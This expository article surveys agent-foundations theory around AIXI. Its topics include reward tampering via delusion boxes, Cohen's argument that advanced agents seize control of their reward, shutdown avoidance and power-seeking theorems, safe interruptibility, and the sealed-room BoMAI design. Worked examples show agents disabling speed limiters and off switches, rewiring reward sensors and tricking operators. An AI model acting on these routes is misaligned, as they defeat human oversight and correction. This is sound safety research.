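A failure of an ideal agent carries over to a weaker one if the argument that the failure occurs uses only features that both agents have. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 9 parcels an hour with a speed limiter and 10 without it, but must spend 5 hours disabling the limiter. Over m hours, it delivers 9m parcels if it leaves the limiter on and 10(m − 5) if it disables it. The robot therefore delivers more parcels by disabling the limiter when m exceeds 50.

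This argument applies to any agent that maximises parcels, knows how to disable the limiter and plans more than 50 hours ahead, even if its computing power is limited. A robot that plans only 40 hours ahead will leave the limiter alone, because it expects 360 parcels from normal work and 350 from disabling it. A robot with a longer horizon will also leave it alone if it expects a 10% chance of wrecking itself in the attempt, because disabling the limiter is then worth 0.9 × 10(m − 5) = 9m − 45, which is always less than 9m. If a more skilful robot cuts the risk to 5%, the value becomes 9.5m − 47.5, and disabling the limiter is better beyond 95 hours. The weaker robots leave the limiter alone only because they plan less far ahead or are less skilful, so improving those abilities removes the protection.

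The agent that always went left in the earlier example considered only three environments, and bad starting weights were enough to stop it from exploring, so that failure doesn't depend on power either. By contrast, de Blanc's theorem about unbounded utility applies only if the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. An agent with a finite list of hypotheses, each with a finite expected utility, can always calculate a finite total.

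Good behaviour is harder to carry over from AIXI to an agent that can be built. AIXI's predictions converge because any computable environment is among its hypotheses, but an agent with a thousand hypotheses may not include the true one. The ranking of agents can also change when the environment can modify an agent's memory. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe a result by Orseau and Ring that in some such environments, the simplest random agent can outperform the most intelligent deterministic one. For example, if the environment keeps resetting the memory to the same state, a deterministic agent repeats the same action forever, while one that flips a coin will sometimes try another.

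### An upper bound on intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy π as its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ and V(π, μ) is the value of the policy there, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the agent that explored first in the earlier example is more intelligent than the one that always went left on the first reference machine, and less intelligent on the second.

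AIXI has the highest possible score because the score is the same average that AIXI maximises. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as the top of a continuous scale. Human-level artificial general intelligence is lower on the scale, and superintelligence lies between the two. The paper defines superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. It illustrates this level with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Nobody can compute the score, so the paper doesn't use it literally. Instead, it uses AIXI as an upper limit to supplement forecasts that extrapolate from present systems.

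The limit applies only to average performance, and *From AGI to ASI* says that a large neural network might beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. AIXI would eventually win as the set widened, provided it had received the same training data.

*From AGI to ASI* compares AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. But thermodynamics does let engineers calculate that an engine running between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most half its heat into work, and they can measure how close a real engine comes to that limit. Nobody can measure how close an AI system comes to AIXI in the same way. The paper also raises the objection that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that people want to be useful in this one.

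A high score isn't evidence of safety either. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, told Will Petillo in an interview that AIXI would be "very, very, very not safe". Someone would still have to give it the right utility function.

### Something exact to disagree about

Kosoy became convinced that AI could be dangerous when she saw how to express the concern mathematically. In a formula like AIXI's, the designer supplies the agent's values as a function, and the rest of the formula works equally well whether or not that function includes human welfare. Someone who expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to be kind can narrow the disagreement by pointing to the step that would make it kind, or by explaining why real agents will differ from the formula.

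An exact definition also lets people discover that they were wrong, as Hutter did about how much AIXI depends on the reference machine. A loose description of an ideal reasoner would have been much harder to refute.

*AIXI*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, calls AIXI agent theory's "perfect rolling sphere", meaning an unrealistic case that people need to understand before harder ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as both a foil and an inspiration. It compares Alexei, an agent who stands outside his environment as AIXI does, with Emmy, who is part of hers. The authors feel they understand how Alexei works and want the same kind of understanding of Emmy. But an exact account of Alexei cannot show how much Emmy resembles him.

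### Practical intelligence may look nothing like AIXI

In the comments on MIRI's post, Jacob Cannell argued that AI is more like computer graphics than traditional computer science. Graphics programmers combine many special-case approximations and judge them by experiment, because the trade-offs are too complicated for proofs. He also thought assuming unlimited computing power could make a problem look harder than it is. An agent that predicts the whole future in detail needs a utility function that covers all of it, whereas a child starts with a small model of the world and develops its values as the model grows.

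Another commenter applied this to the diamond problem. AIXI can replace every rough description of the world with one complete model, so it makes sense to ask what happens when that model has no carbon atoms. A limited agent would use several models and turn to the subatomic one only when the extra precision was worth the computing time. Its designers would need to keep the concept of carbon consistent between models, a problem the commenter expected researchers to solve anyway while building practical AI.

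Nate Soares, who wrote the post, replied that people could have defended the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned with large collections of hand-written rules, in the same way. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and these made a class of improvised methods obsolete. Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced them in most others.

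Cannell's account fits the later history better. *From AGI to ASI*, which has Hutter and Legg among its authors, concedes that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But Soares also defended theory as a way to understand systems built by other methods. For example, probability theory shows that a Bayesian learner that initially gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it, regardless of how the learner was built.

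### What an idealisation can leave out

An unbounded model can also remove the difficulty that researchers wanted to study. AIXI, for example, is separate from its environment, so it can't be used to study how an agent should reason about damage to its own hardware. A theory of agents that build successors becomes trivial if the first agent can simulate the second exactly. That assumption requires the first agent to be larger than the second, which excludes the interesting case of an agent that builds something at least as capable as itself.

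Researchers can also hide a difficulty in an undefined term. A theorist might say that an agent should maximise its expected reward plus R, where R is the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware. Nobody can write a program that calculates R, even though the formula looks complete. Similarly, an early chess theorist could have written about "the ideal goodness of a move" without getting any closer to Shannon's search. Researchers can detect this mistake by trying to write the program for an imaginary computer of unlimited size and seeing which part they cannot fill in.

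Kosoy's research programme, the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, starts from AIXI and the standard theory of reinforcement learning and tries to add what is missing. One goal is a prior that covers a wide range of environments but still allows efficient learning. Others are agents that can work with partial descriptions of worlds too complex for them to simulate, utility functions that depend on things the agent can't observe directly, and bounds on how much data an agent needs. If this works, AIXI will have been a useful starting point even if no practical agent resembles it.

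### Whether there is a theory to find

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a simple theory. He used the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness" (quoted in the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*). Momentum is mass times velocity for any ordinary object, whereas an organism's evolutionary fitness depends on its genes, body and surroundings, which no biologist can reduce to a short equation. Ngo didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he didn't count physics as a simple theory of biology.

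Kosoy replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically, as an organism's expected number of descendants. She also argued that a general theory can be much simpler than any of the things it covers. No short formula describes the coastline of Africa, but a theory of planets could show which continent shapes are possible and which are likely.

Ngo doubted that such general conclusions would help. The theory of evolution implies that species evolve faster when there are predators around, and a comparable theory of intelligence might imply that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar environments. Neither would help an engineer build a better bird or a safer AI. Another participant pointed out that people didn't need to understand most of how birds work to build aircraft that fly faster than any bird. But aircraft designers chose shapes that their theory could handle, and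 engineers who train a neural network don't choose its inner workings that way.

Ngo later came to hold something close to the view he had criticised. Others in the debate never accepted his framing. Some said they studied ideal agents because they were confused about agency, and that they didn't need to assume a neat theory existed.

### Working without experiments

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they can behave. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argued that this work doesn't need experiments. He compared it to Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, which didn't depend on testing any machine. A computation is the same on any hardware, and Altair expects this to be true of agency as well. The powerful agents that interest him don't exist yet, and he thinks building one to test would be too dangerous.

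A commenter on *Agent foundations* objected that Turing is a misleading example, because people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. The commenter added that researchers can already test their theories on humans and AI models, and that if a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems. Another reader replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few successes such as information theory can justify many failures. The first commenter answered that the successful theories had survived because scientists tested them.

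Altair's position depends on his view, stated in August 2025, that existing models don't show the phenomenon he studies. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that view harder to defend, because the break-in is at least the kind of behaviour a theory of capable agents ought to cover.

### From theory to engineering

Kosoy wants both experiments and theory, but thinks theory has fallen further behind. Her main argument is that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory, because behaviour may change abruptly outside the tested range. In the speed limiter example, tests of robots with horizons of 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours would never show one disabling its limiter. Nothing in those results would suggest that a robot with a horizon of 60 hours would do so, but a one-line calculation gives the threshold.

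Kosoy compares AI research with climate science. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, which gives scientists grounds for projecting temperatures nobody has yet measured. Without that explanation, they would have only a correlation, and people could keep arguing about its cause. She thinks AI research currently lacks such an explanation. However, the robot's threshold was easy to calculate because its objective and options were known exactly, which is not the case for a trained system.

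Kosoy sees three ways theory could still be applied in practice. One is that researchers might develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with a theory of agents, which would let them prove claims about trained systems, or at least argue for them rigorously. This is a long way off. Existing theorems show that for arbitrary data, learning can be infeasible even when the network can represent the right answer exactly. Training works on real data anyway, so the real world must have some helpful property, but nobody has described it in general.

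Alternatively, researchers could use the theory to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. The algorithms would have to be as capable as deep learning, or people would have little reason to use them.

The remaining possibility is to work by analogy. Q-learning is a simple method that estimates the future reward of each action, and mathematicians have proved results about it. Engineers based deep Q-learning on it, using a neural network to make the estimates, although the proofs don't apply to the new version. They might similarly base a practical system on a toy agent that someone has proved safe. The proof would give them a reason to choose the design, but it wouldn't guarantee that the practical system is safe.

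Theoretical work like this takes time. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and that any delay from regulation would be most useful if people spent it on theory. By then MIRI, which had supported her work, had turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought there wasn't enough time left to develop the theory.

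## Deriving what an ideal agent will do

A researcher can predict what a value-maximising agent will do by calculating the value of each option and comparing the results. The comparison often takes only a line or two of arithmetic, so disputes about a prediction are usually about its assumptions, such as what the agent believes or how its designers defined reward. Theorists have used this method to argue that ideal agents will tamper with their rewards, that whether an agent avoids its own destruction can depend on whether its rewards are positive or negative, and that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

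### The delusion box

Suppose the warehouse robot gets its reward from a scanner that counts deliveries, and honest work gives a reward of 0.7 per step. The robot could instead rewire the scanner, which takes five steps with no reward and then gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Over m steps, honest work gives a total of 0.7m and tampering gives m − 5. With 16 steps left, honest work is better, by 11.2 to 11. With 17 steps, tampering is better, by 12 to 11.9, and each further step adds 0.3 to the difference. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step instead of stopping at a fixed horizon, tampering is better when γ⁵ is greater than 0.7, which means γ is above about 0.93.

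The robot that disabled its speed limiter made a similar calculation but kept delivering parcels, whereas a robot that has rewired its scanner has no further reason to deliver any.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalised this situation with a *delusion box*, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Each action has two parts, a program for the box to run and an ordinary action in the world outside it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know from the start that its actions work this way, but Ring and Orseau assumed that it had explored enough to think so. They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

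The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report a reward of 1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth 0.7 per step if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is at most 0.7p + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/1.3, or about 77%. In general the threshold is 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward for honest work. This bound is cautious because it assumes honest work earns the maximum reward if the box doesn't exist. If honest work earns 0.7 whether or not the box exists, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 70%.

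A goal-seeking agent receives a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The reward starts at 1 and halves with every step the agent takes. Suppose that actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, but a box can display the right observations in three, and the agent assigns probability p to the box doing so. The expected reward is then at least p/8 for using the box and at most 1/1024 for actually reaching the goal. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p is greater than 1/128, which is less than 1%.

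A prediction-seeking agent earns a reward for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to a constant output, after which all its predictions are correct.

The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it tries to eliminate as much of the total weight of its hypotheses about the environment as possible. Suppose four equally weighted hypotheses remain, all of them include a delusion box, and one look at the outside world would show which is true. Looking eliminates three quarters of the remaining weight. If the agent sets the box to display zeros instead, all four hypotheses predict the zeros, so it eliminates nothing. The agent has no reason to use the box, because it can't distinguish these hypotheses using an observation it chose for itself.

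Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent applies only if the agent already knows the true environment when it plans, and it rules out only constant use of the box. They expected a learning agent to eventually act the same way, and concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent is still vulnerable to the problem of Orseau's detuned television when chance is involved. It also has no reason to deliver parcels unless a delivery would teach it something.

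The other three agents use the box because their utility depends only on their inputs. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* gives this explanation and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes removing the incentive to use the box by defining utility on the agent's model of the world, which must then be accurate.

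### How an agent would discover that tampering pays

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent already thinks a delusion box is likely. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find this out for itself. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

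Up to now, the reward has equalled both the number on the display and the number in front of the camera, so the agent's history fits two hypotheses. The first is that reward comes from the display, in which case the agent can get more by improving the world. The second is that reward comes from whatever the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens, and the reward will match the number on the paper. A better sensor wouldn't help, because some physical signal always has to carry the reward to the agent, and no observation can refute the hypothesis that this signal determines the reward.

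In the interview Cohen gave six premises that lead from this example to an agent that seizes control of its reward.

1. The agent works out where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's reason is that some valuable tasks require it. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, for instance, has to guess early in each one what scores points.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information that is worth having. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, but he has designed one that breaks this premise on purpose.
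3. It doesn't consider the camera hypothesis far less plausible than the display hypothesis. This fails for a chess program, because "winning is rewarded" is much simpler than a story about a planet with a computer on it that someone could interfere with. An agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers gets the second hypothesis almost for free.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test uses up too much of the time that matters to it.
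5. With enough ways to act, some plan for taking control probably exists, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. The interviewer doubted this, since large and well-organised groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. Cohen regards this as clear.

The scanner example shows how the premises about planning, plausibility and cost work together. Suppose testing whether tampering works takes one step, which earns no reward. A robot with 100 steps left that never tests collects 70. If it tests first, it collects 94 over the remaining 99 steps if tampering works and 69.3 if it doesn't. If the probability that tampering works is p, the expected total after testing is 69.3 + 24.7p, which exceeds 70 once p is above about 3%. With only 20 steps left, the expected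 total is 13.3 + 0.7p, which never exceeds the 14 from honest work. An agent that puts p at one in a billion, as a chess program might, would need more than two billion steps left before testing was worthwhile.

The interviewer also raised a broader objection, which he attributed to Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" and a follow-up to it. Training uses reward to select some behaviours over others, as a breeder might select the dogs best at a trick. The dogs need not know about the breeder or want anything from him. If trained systems are like this, they may never form hypotheses about reward, in which case the first premise fails. Cohen answered that a system that has to discover its goals while working must treat some of its observations as evidence about those goals. It could then tamper with those observations, whatever they are called. He accepted that a system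 trained for one narrow task might simply pursue that task.

The conclusion is so drastic because the agent has a long horizon. If it only held paper in front of the camera, people would soon switch it off, so it can't count on its reward until it has removed their ability to interfere. Even then, if more energy could lower the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would use the energy, since its objective includes no penalty for doing so. People need some of the same energy to grow food. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, centres on this competition for resources.

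Cohen didn't think guardian agents would solve the problem. If they are capable enough to matter, the same premises apply to them, and the first agent can offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for not interfering. He considered the outcome likely in practice if people build such agents, though he said it could take another 80 years.

### Death as missing probability

An agent that controls its reward has little to lose except that control. Ring and Orseau studied this by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0 forever. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code has survived. Maximising reward is therefore the same as maximising survival.

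This agent can still watch for danger because it has to falsify only the reward, not the rest of what it observes. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, since the constant output that makes its predictions always right also hides any threat to its code. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it must keep learning as well as survive.

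The equivalence with survival depends on the agent receiving a reward of 0 after its code is lost. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that AIXI's definition implicitly includes a similar reward of 0, although Hutter never wrote one into the formula.

AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs that fit its history so far will run forever without printing another observation. Identifying all such programs would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so AIXI has to keep them. Suppose programs with 60% of the weight predict a green light next, 30% predict a red one, and 10% never print anything more. The probabilities then add up to only 0.9. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a *semimeasure*.

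Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so if no observation arrives, it never acts again. They compared this with an environment where the agent instead has that probability of entering a death state, which it can't leave and where it gets a reward of 0 forever. They proved that every policy has the same value in both environments. The proof divides the possible futures into those where the agent survives, which contribute the same amount in both, and those where it dies, which contribute nothing because their probability is multiplied by zero.

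Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 a step for ten steps, and one of its actions would kill it immediately. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

In most of reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward makes no difference, because each option loses the same amount. Here the agent loses reward only for the steps it lives through. If death were an explicit state whose reward also dropped by 1, living would be worth −5 and dying −10, so the agent would choose to live. Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. They proved that the agent avoids this action if rewards are never negative and some other option has a positive value, and takes it if all rewards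 are negative. They suggested that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, but warned that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of dying from experience, and that experience is misleading. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe world and a world that kills it with probability 10% at each step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the agent is still alive after 20 steps, it therefore gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. It reaches these estimates even if the dangerous world is the real one, because only its death could correct them, and death would end its learning. Martin and colleagues proved more generally that in any computable environment with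 a risk of death, AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step tends to zero.

This happens only for actions the agent takes. An agent that always stays away from a cliff has no experience that would weaken its belief that jumping would kill it. Only an agent that takes deadly risks and survives them becomes confident that it can't die.

### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

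In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death at all. They know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop printing when the agent is in danger. The program may just be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. In the example of the lights, the probability of green could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, and that of red anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent values each plan by the least favourable probabilities within these limits, a calculation called a *Choquet integral*.

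When rewards run from 0 to 1, the least favourable future gives a reward of 0 forever, so every plan has the same value as it did when the missing probability was treated as death. Subtracting 1 from every reward now has a different effect, because the least favourable future then gives −1 per step. Over ten steps, the action that leads to no further observations is worth −10 and carrying on is worth −5, so the agent still prefers to live.

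The two interpretations can disagree even when all rewards are positive. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before that reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is therefore worth 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth only 2/3 if the end of the interaction means death.

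If the missing probability means ignorance, the agent fills in the missing future with the lowest reward in this environment, 1. When the interaction ends at the first step, which has probability 1/2, the whole future is worth 1. When it ends at the second, with probability 1/4, the future is worth 1.5, because the agent has already received one reward of 2. The expected value over all the steps is 4/3, so the agent should now take the risk. That is a bad decision if the missing probability really was death, and the mathematics can't show which interpretation is right. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst case.

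### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have replied that stories like this project human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute by proving a result about reward functions in general, without assuming that the agent has human-like instincts. Each of their agents knows its environment, so it doesn't need a universal prior. The environment has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy for those rewards.

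In the smallest case, an agent goes left or right. Going left leads to one end state, and going right leads to a fork with three. The agent stays in its end state forever and maximizes its long-run average reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right three times in four. If the state on the left is shutdown and the right side has 999 end states, going right is optimal 99.9% of the time.

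Turner and colleagues don't need to assume independent draws. They start with any reward function, such as one that gives the four end states rewards of 9, 4, 2 and 1, and look at all 24 ways of rearranging these numbers. The 9 is on the left in six arrangements and on the right in 18.

The proof in more complicated environments uses a swap. When the 9 is on the left, exchanging the rewards of the left end state and the first end state on the right moves the 9 to the right. Different arrangements produce different results when swapped, so every arrangement that favours left has its own partner that favours right. At least half of the arrangements with a single best direction therefore favour right. In this example the majority is strict, because the 12 arrangements with the 9 in the second or third state on the right are not partners of any arrangement favouring left.

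The same reasoning works whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that a swap of states turns every possibility in the smaller set into one in the larger. If the agent discounts the future, the copy has to include the route as well as the destination, and real environments rarely have such exact symmetry. If the agent maximises average reward, only the long-run destinations have to match, so the theorem is much easier to apply. These destinations can also be cycles or random patterns of movement, provided the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining options.

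Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example, keeping the rules of the game but allowing any reward function, not just the usual score. In one position, if the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on its final screen forever. The other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward will therefore not go left. The theorem itself shows only that such agents tend not to end up in any one state. They might still pass through it, as a robot might pause at one spot in a room. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, because it can't leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

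Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by the average reward an optimal agent can obtain from a given state across many reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards has an expected value of n/(n + 1), so the dead end on the left has a power of 1/2 and the fork on the right has 3/4. But a state with more power isn't always the better choice for most goals. An action can raise the average by greatly increasing the reward for a few reward functions while being a detour for all the others, and they give an example of this.

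The agent's horizon matters here, as it did for tampering. If the agent cares only about the reward in the next state, the three end states beyond the fork make no difference. Left and right are then equally likely to be optimal when rewards are drawn independently.

The theorem's "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. A designer who wants the agent to shut down can put the 9 on the left, and an optimal agent will then go left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Critics have also questioned whether such a count applies to trained systems. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with many options will take options away from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that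 far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their proofs cover a single agent in an environment where no one else has goals.

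## Designing an agent to have a provable property

Turner and colleagues' theorem predicts that most reward functions will lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown. A designer who wants a different result has to change the agent's definition, prove that the new agent has the desired property, and work out how much capability it loses. Researchers have done this for agents that don't learn from interruptions, agents with no reason to influence anything outside a sealed room, and agents that leave unfamiliar situations to a trusted mentor. Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and checks its actions with a cautious predictor.

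### Safely interruptible agents

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from the yard. On half its trips to the yard, it rains and someone shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip to the yard is now worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong used a similar example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) to ask how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

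Their solution is to override the agent's policy and leave its environment unchanged. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as stopping or backing away from a ledge. The policy that it actually follows is

θₜ · I · π′ + (1 − θₜ · I) · π,

where π is the agent's own policy, π′ is the interruption policy, I is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys. This probability has to start below 1, because an agent that always stopped at the same spot would never learn what lies beyond it. One of their schedules sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. The robot then ignores the button one time in ten on its 100th visit and one time in a hundred on its 10,000th. Designers can make it more obedient from the start, but it will then explore those places more slowly.

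An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while the agent's own policy still approaches the best one for a world without interruptions. The comparison uses the history that the interrupted agent produces. The agent comes to act as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have before.

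An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive isn't safely interruptible. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the agent gives each step's reward half the weight of the previous step's. It can stay where it is and receive 0.9 per step, or receive 1 per step on a route through a place where someone may force it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If the agent expects to be interrupted at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, so the agent avoids the place where people can interrupt it.

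Sarsa is a standard algorithm that, like Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state. After each step, both move an estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent takes. In the counterexample, Q-learning comes to value the route at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 however often people interrupt, because its update uses the best next action even when a different one is forced. Sarsa's estimate averages in the forced actions and comes to no more than 1.75, so the agent learns to avoid the route. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They made Sarsa safely interruptible by changing the update after an interruption to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

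These proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. A warehouse with a staircase violates the reachability assumption if the robot could fall down it and not get back up. The proofs also assume that the interruption comes through the channel the designers built and acts on the robot's policy. If a person carries the robot indoors instead, the robot can still learn from this as an event in its environment.

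Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for a much broader class of environments. AIXI was unsuitable because it isn't asymptotically optimal, so they adapted an agent by Lattimore and Hutter. This agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a list that fits its history, with occasional bursts of random exploration. They proved that it is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, meaning that its average loss approaches zero over time. They presented this as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But at step t the agent obeys with probability 1 − 1/ln(t + 1), which is only 93% after a million steps and 95% after a billion. It also never stops exploring at random, so it has no protection against traps.

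Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions between choice and execution, including safety filters and worn-out motors. How a learning algorithm responds to these changes depends on which next action its update assumes. Researchers had thought that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper describing small test environments, gives this explanation. But Langlois and Everitt showed that one version of Sarsa, which is on-policy, behaves just like Q-learning.

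Evolution strategies and other algorithms that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest reward take every interruption into account. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes these algorithms as both disguising their policies and trying to disable the off switch. Sarsa tried to disable the switch when its updates used the executed action. Q-learning neither disguised its policy nor tried to disable the switch. However, an agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself, so the robot would plan as if its worn brakes still worked.

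Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats interruptibility as part of corrigibility, which means building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. It doesn't remove the agent's other reasons to gain power, such as controlling its reward.

### BoMAI: an agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to have no incentive to seize the reward, because every reward is final before the agent can affect the outside world. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximises reward only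 for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.7 points per step. BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to rewire something outside. But if he leaves after step 50, the agent loses the 35 points it would have earned in the remaining steps, and nothing he does outside can add to that episode's total. The scanner-rewiring robot gained from tampering because it had many steps left to collect the reward.

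BoMAI has to learn about the world before it can do useful work. It plans each episode using the hypothesis about its environment that is most probable at the start of the episode. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The mentor takes over with probability p, which is a constant η times the amount G that the agent expects to learn from such an episode, up to a maximum of 1. The expected gain from each episode is therefore at least p × G, which is at least p²/η. If the agent's prior leaves it a total of H to learn, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most ηH. For example, if ηH is 100, the expected number of episodes in which p is at least 10% is no more than 10,000.

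Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among its hypotheses. They expect it to do far better than the mentor, but haven't proved this.

The sealed room doesn't remove the ambiguity that Cohen illustrated with the magic box. Reward could be what the operator types or what a memory cell in the computer contains. Under the memory hypothesis, BoMAI might gain reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside the room that later alters the cell.

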